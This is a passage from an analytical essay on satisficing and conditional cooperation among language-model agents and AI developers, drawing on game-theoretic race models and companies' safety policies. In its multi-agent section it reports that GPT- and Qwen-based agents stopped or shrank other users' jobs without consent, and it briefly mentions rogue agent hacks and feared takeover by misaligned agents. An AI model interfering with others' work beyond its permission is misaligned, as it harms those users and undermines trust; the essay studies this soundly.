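Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so luck may explain some of the differences. Rounding also hid small advantages, because a strategy with two members needed to score roughly 12 percent above average to gain a third member. The results agree with the models of evolving populations on one point: satisficers that start by cooperating need matches long enough to react.

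### Whether language models settle for good enough

Payne and Alloui-Cros also recorded how often each model cooperated after each outcome. These figures let us distinguish satisficers from conditional cooperators by what they do after defecting against a cooperator. The table gives the figures from a tournament with three language models and adds two kinds of satisficer that always switch when dissatisfied.

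| Last round (player, partner) | Satisficer, aspiration 0 to 1 | Pavlov | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Cooperate, defect | 0% | 0% | 9% | 47% | 63% |
| Defect, cooperate | 0% | 0% | 16% | 32% | 65% |
| Defect, defect | 0% | 100% | 15% | 16% | 40% |

Claude usually returned to cooperation after exploiting its partner, which a satisficer would not do. Gemini comes close to a satisficer with an aspiration between 0 and 1. But grim trigger, a strategy that defects forever after its partner's first defection, would produce the same pattern as that satisficer, so the figures are not enough to tell which rule Gemini follows. Gemini's behaviour across tournaments counts against satisficing, because it defected from the start when matches were likely to end immediately, and a satisficer ignores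 how long a match will last. Gemini also discussed the opponent's likely behaviour in about three quarters of its written explanations.

The instructions make satisficing even harder to detect. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximize their total score. The models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), which played matches of 100 rounds with fixed or changing partners, were given the same goal. A model that obeys such an instruction has no reason to stop at an acceptable payoff. A direct test would leave the goal unspecified, let the model earn an acceptable payoff, and check whether it looked for a better one. No such experiment on repeated games appears to have been published.

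Other studies offer only indirect evidence. Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not affect an optimizer, but it could affect a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that payoff size changed how models played the prisoner's dilemma. However, GPT-4o and Mistral Large moved in opposite directions, so a shared aspiration level cannot explain the result.

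*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) looks at when a single agent stops searching for information. Even when agents judged the results useless, they rarely stopped for that reason. Telling them the stopping rule, the cost of searching or the number of useless results so far did not solve the problem, and none of these worked as well as having the software enforce the rule. The paper studies giving up on a failing search rather than accepting a good result, but it suggests that telling a language model to stop at "good enough" might not make it a reliable satisficer.

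Developers can instead program the satisficing rule directly. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) compares a satisficing learner with an optimizing one in tasks without an opponent. It finds that the satisficer never stops exploring if its aspiration is too high, a problem that satisficers in repeated games also have.

### Many agents with different users

AI agents increasingly share resources with agents that work for other people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. It tested five recent models in four settings, including researchers sharing a computing budget and patients seeking urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The study does not compare satisficers with optimizers, because the agents had tools and real tasks instead of a payoff table, but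 it does show how agents can unintentionally fail each other.

With the shared computing budget, separate Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result when they could exchange messages and 7 percent when they could not. The coordinator achieved 64 percent. Larger groups did worse partly because many agents never acted. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that acted fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. The study does not show that the inactive agents had judged the outcome good enough, though they may look satisfied.

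Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher overall scores than runs of the same scenario without it. The overall score therefore rewarded behaviour that the affected users would probably object to, much as two sellers' joint profit doesn't count the effect on their customers.

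Separate agents did not always do worse. In the clinic, their disadvantage was small for three of the five models when each patient gave all the relevant information in one call. Clearer instructions also raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents there from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped.

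Identical agents can also have trouble dividing up a task. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services with limited capacity, without seeing each other's choices. When all of them responded to the same good news about one service, the other went unused, and the group completed fewer jobs than if each agent had chosen at random with suitable probabilities. Two copies of a satisficer can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because it rewards them for doing the same thing, but sharing limited capacity requires agents to make different choices.

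## Competition between AI developers

The companies that build AI agents are also in a repeated game with each other. Whenever they train or release a model, they choose between spending more time on safety and moving faster. An optimizing developer chooses the most profitable option every time. A satisficing developer would decide what level of revenue or capability is good enough and, once it reached that level, stop giving up safety for speed. No leading developer appears to have published a level it considers good enough.

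A company's behaviour rarely reveals whether it is a satisficer or an optimizer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic, the company he runs, has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. A satisficer might do that, but so might an optimizer that feared a damaging accident, or one that was ahead and wanted its rivals to slow down too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down.

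### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level. If the AI is unsafe, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

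Suppose two teams know each other's capability, one leads by 0.3, and their enmity is e. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by choosing a level just below s − 0.3. Winning this way is worth about s − 0.3 to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader is therefore secure only if s is at most 0.3/e. When enmity is 1, the leader chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. When enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 40 percent, and at 0.3 or below the leader can be completely safe. The race is thus safer for both teams when a team regards its rival's safe success as almost good enough.

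*Racing to the precipice* reports that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger of an AI disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But the teams in the paper's model race only once, so none can respond to what a rival did earlier.

### Safe and unsafe developers

In *To regulate or not* (2019), the computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues added rounds to the race. In each round, a developer chooses safe or unsafe work. Safe work costs c, while unsafe work costs nothing and is s times as fast. A developer needs W rounds of safe work to finish, or W/s rounds of unsafe work. With probability p_r, an unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses what it has earned.

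In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers share an income of b per round in proportion to their speed, so two equally fast developers get b/2 each. If only one is unsafe, it is s times as fast and gets sb/(s + 1), while the safe one gets b/(s + 1). Safe developers then pay a safety cost of c. The first developer to finish wins a prize, B, and developers that finish together share it.

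With c = 1, b = 6, s = 1.5, W = 90, B = 900 and a disaster risk of 50 percent, an unsafe developer finishes in 60 rounds. If its rival is safe, the prize therefore adds 15 per round to the unsafe developer's income of 3.6. The risk of disaster cuts the total from 18.6 to 9.3. The table shows average payoffs per round with and without the prize.

| Match | With the prize | Without it |
|---|---|---|
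| Safe developer with safe developer | 7 | 2 |
| Safe developer with unsafe developer | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Unsafe developer with safe developer | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe developer with unsafe developer | 5.25 | 1.5 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma with the prize and a stag hunt without it. In the stag hunt, each developer does best by doing what the other does.

The prize also makes retaliation almost useless. Suppose a safe developer switches to unsafe work as soon as it sees its rival do so. The two then move at the same speed, but the rival stays half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Retaliation lowers the rival's average payoff only from 9.3 to 9.0, still well above the 7 it would earn by being safe. Retaliation removes the gain from defecting only if the prize is smaller than about 178, which is roughly what a safe developer earns from its products during the whole race.

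*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) divides the outcomes into three regions by the risk of disaster. With the numbers above, both developers earn more by being unsafe when the risk is below one third, and unsafe work spreads. When the risk is above about 71 percent, they earn more by being safe, and safe work spreads. In between, they would earn more if both were safe, but selection favours unsafe work. These comparisons count only the developers' payoffs, not harm to others.

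A satisficer faces a further problem in this model, because disasters are rare and come late. Until one happens, two unsafe developers each earn 3 per round from their products, while two safe developers each earn 2. A satisficer that tries unsafe work soon comes to expect 3, so the 2 from safe work no longer satisfies it. Because it learns by trial and error, it learns about the risk only after the disaster.

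### People in a race experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play such a race in pairs. Safe work moved a player forward one step, and unsafe work moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

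The results did not support either of the two preregistered hypotheses. Players did not choose unsafe work significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one, other things equal. Players who fell behind took more risks, and those who were ahead tended to take fewer.

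That pattern resembles satisficing with an aspiration tied to the rival's position, since a player who is ahead has less reason to change. But a satisficer would react to its own results, while these players reacted strongly to what their rival had done. The researchers also built an evolutionary model with four strategies. At low risk, developers that were always unsafe did best. At intermediate risk, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at the highest risk it was to start safe and then copy.

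In the models from earlier sections, satisficers did well when the same few players met many times, gained little by defecting, could observe their payoffs, had a safe action to fall back on, and survived long enough to benefit from cooperation. The AI industry meets some of these conditions better than others.

### How long the same developers will compete

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If each company releases one major model every three months and each release counts as a round, the 160 rounds that a slow satisficer takes to stop cooperating with a defector would last 40 years, and the 15 rounds that a faster one takes would last almost four years.

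AI developers may not have much time to learn to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried in September that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which is two to four rounds if each round lasts three months. Companies cannot learn to cooperate by trial and error in so few rounds, but they can read each other's announcements. For example, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on AI within hours of Amodei's second essay.

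The race might also end with a single winner. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. If that process reinforced itself, a lead of a few months could become permanent. The game would then have a last round, and a developer that cut corners to win it would face no retaliation, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

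*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems may coexist. So far, the market looks more like coexistence. Leads are short, and Karpf describes Anthropic as outcompeting OpenAI, so an early lead has not been decisive. He also mentions that Anthropic spoke of a potential $30 trillion market before its stock market listing. Several companies could share a market of that size for years.

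These two views correspond to the two columns of the table in the numerical example. A developer's choice depends on the prize it expects, so a company that believes a decisive lead is possible has reason to race even if it is mistaken. The short leads of recent years are good evidence of how the competition has worked so far, but much weaker evidence of what happens once AI does most of the research.

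### How many developers have to hold back

METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems, lists twelve developers with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If all twelve were dissatisfied and each independently switched to safe work half the time, the chance that they would all switch in the same round would be 1 in 4,096. For three developers, it would be 1 in 8. Only developers near the front can set the pace, so three may be the more realistic number for a slowdown among US companies.

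Developers further behind still matter if they publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the published weights. If the leading developers slow down, those behind them have more time to catch up.

Companies have one advantage over satisficers because they can negotiate instead of waiting until they all happen to switch together. Agreement is still hard to reach, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* expected OpenAI to struggle to get all the leading developers to agree. More than 1,200 employees of such companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter states that the world lacks these tools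 (Fortune, 2026).

### What a developer gains by cutting safety

Safety measures take computing power and development time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over competitors.

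In the example, an unsafe developer earns 9.3 against a safe one and 5.25 against an unsafe one. The total, 14.55, is slightly more than the 14 it would earn from two rounds of mutual safety. When payoffs have this property, an opponent that understands a satisficer can profit from exploiting it repeatedly, which could undo cooperation. The payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma do not have this property.

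Amodei believes that competition sometimes rewards responsible developers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, safe developers recover part of the advantage they lose by moving more slowly. However, he is an interested party, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a "race to the bottom".

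### What developers can see

A basic satisficer needs to see only its own payoffs. AI developers know their revenue, but revenue is a poor measure of the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet. A developer that wants to respond to its rivals' safety measures also has to know what those measures are.

Much of the information AI developers need about their rivals' conduct is missing or arrives late. According to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI disclosed at the end of November that it had paused the training of its most capable model in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A rival that learned of the pause only then could no longer reciprocate by pausing too.

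OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits that use a shared measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). According to 凤凰网, Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture some of what models gain by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

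Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to a slower pace, and Anthropic has begun to do it. What the evaluators disclose will matter, because Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Information about safety measures, by contrast, lets a cautious developer confirm that its rivals are cautious too.

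### What the safety policies allow if rivals do not hold back

AI developers have no fallback as safe as defection in the prisoner's dilemma. A company can match a reckless rival's speed, but doing so adds a second source of danger, and a large enough disaster would harm both companies and everyone else.

Three leading AI developers state in their safety policies that their own measures may depend on what other developers do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes recommendations for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes some measures as effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI writes that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

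| Company | Situation | What the company may or will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, while it keeps a significant lead |
| Anthropic | All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements, under certain conditions |
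| Google | Similar public models have few safeguards | Count the added risk of its own release as probably low |

Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean roughly a model that could take over or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Its two promises to delay do not cover the case in which close rivals have such models and weak safeguards, where the prisoner's dilemma is strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the promises do not cover. It also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

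OpenAI sets four conditions for adjusting its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every developer observed this last condition, they could not lower their safeguards step by step in response to each other, because none could go below the others. The clause dates from 2025. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company still used it two weeks later to classify its Astra model.

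GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's earlier, stricter rule committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic confirms that this commitment did not depend on what other developers did. The company dropped it in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new clauses are closer to conditional cooperation than to satisficing, because they depend on what rivals do rather than on whether the company's own results are good enough. In the version of the example without a prize, such policies could keep everybody safe, since no developer gains by defecting first. But if safeguards had already slipped across the industry, the same policies could keep them weak.

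### Whether a cautious developer would survive

A developer that earns less than its rivals may run out of money before it benefits from its caution. In Dixon's model, firms have to earn at least the average profit because investors accept nothing less. Karpf describes AI companies as racing for market share and investors' cash. Anthropic went public in November 2026, which gives shareholders more opportunity to compare it with its competitors. But it had two profitable quarters in a row before that, and a profitable company depends less on new capital.

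AI developers have survived short interruptions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Earlier in the year, it had also suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Karpf still considered Anthropic the leader in September. But OpenAI slowed down the same summer, pausing its most advanced training and moving resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. So these events do not show what happens to a company that stops alone, or for a year.

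### How rules and verification would change the payoffs

A fine for unsafe work would directly change the developers' payoffs. In the example with the prize, an unsafe developer gains 2.3 per round against a safe rival, so a fine above that amount makes safe work the better reply. If the rival is unsafe, safe work is better only if the fine exceeds 3.85. A fine of 3 could therefore keep a safe industry safe, but it would not make an unsafe one safe. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, each fine would have to be twice as large to have the same effect, so better verification can substitute for higher fines.

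Such fines can also do harm. When the risk of disaster is only 10 percent, two unsafe developers average 9.45 each, compared with 7 for two safe ones, so forcing both to be safe leaves them worse off. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) also finds conditions under which taking risks is better for society as well as for the developer. Han and his colleagues propose punishing only developers that break a safety commitment they made voluntarily. In their model, this greatly reduces unsafe work where it does harm without suppressing useful innovation. GovAI notes that companies' voluntary safety frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

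Speed limits act on a different part of the payoff, the speed advantage of unsafe work. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. If such a rule cut the advantage from 50 percent to 8 percent, a developer in the example facing a safe rival would earn slightly less by being unsafe than by being safe. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each increase. Such limits would come close to a shared definition of "good enough" that rises as confidence in safety grows.

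Developers could also pause together. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a company whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities should pause the relevant work, and that other companies should do the same once they hear of it, so that no company falls behind by being careful. One version of the scheme relies entirely on public pressure. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support because they are legally difficult, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for government measures that "shift incentives".

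AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, before an international agreement. But domestic rules do not reach developers abroad. In the example, a company that has to be safe while its rival is unsafe earns 1.4 per round, instead of the 5.25 it would earn if it were unsafe too. The last step of Amodei's plan is therefore to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments such as China's, to the extent that each side can verify what the other does.
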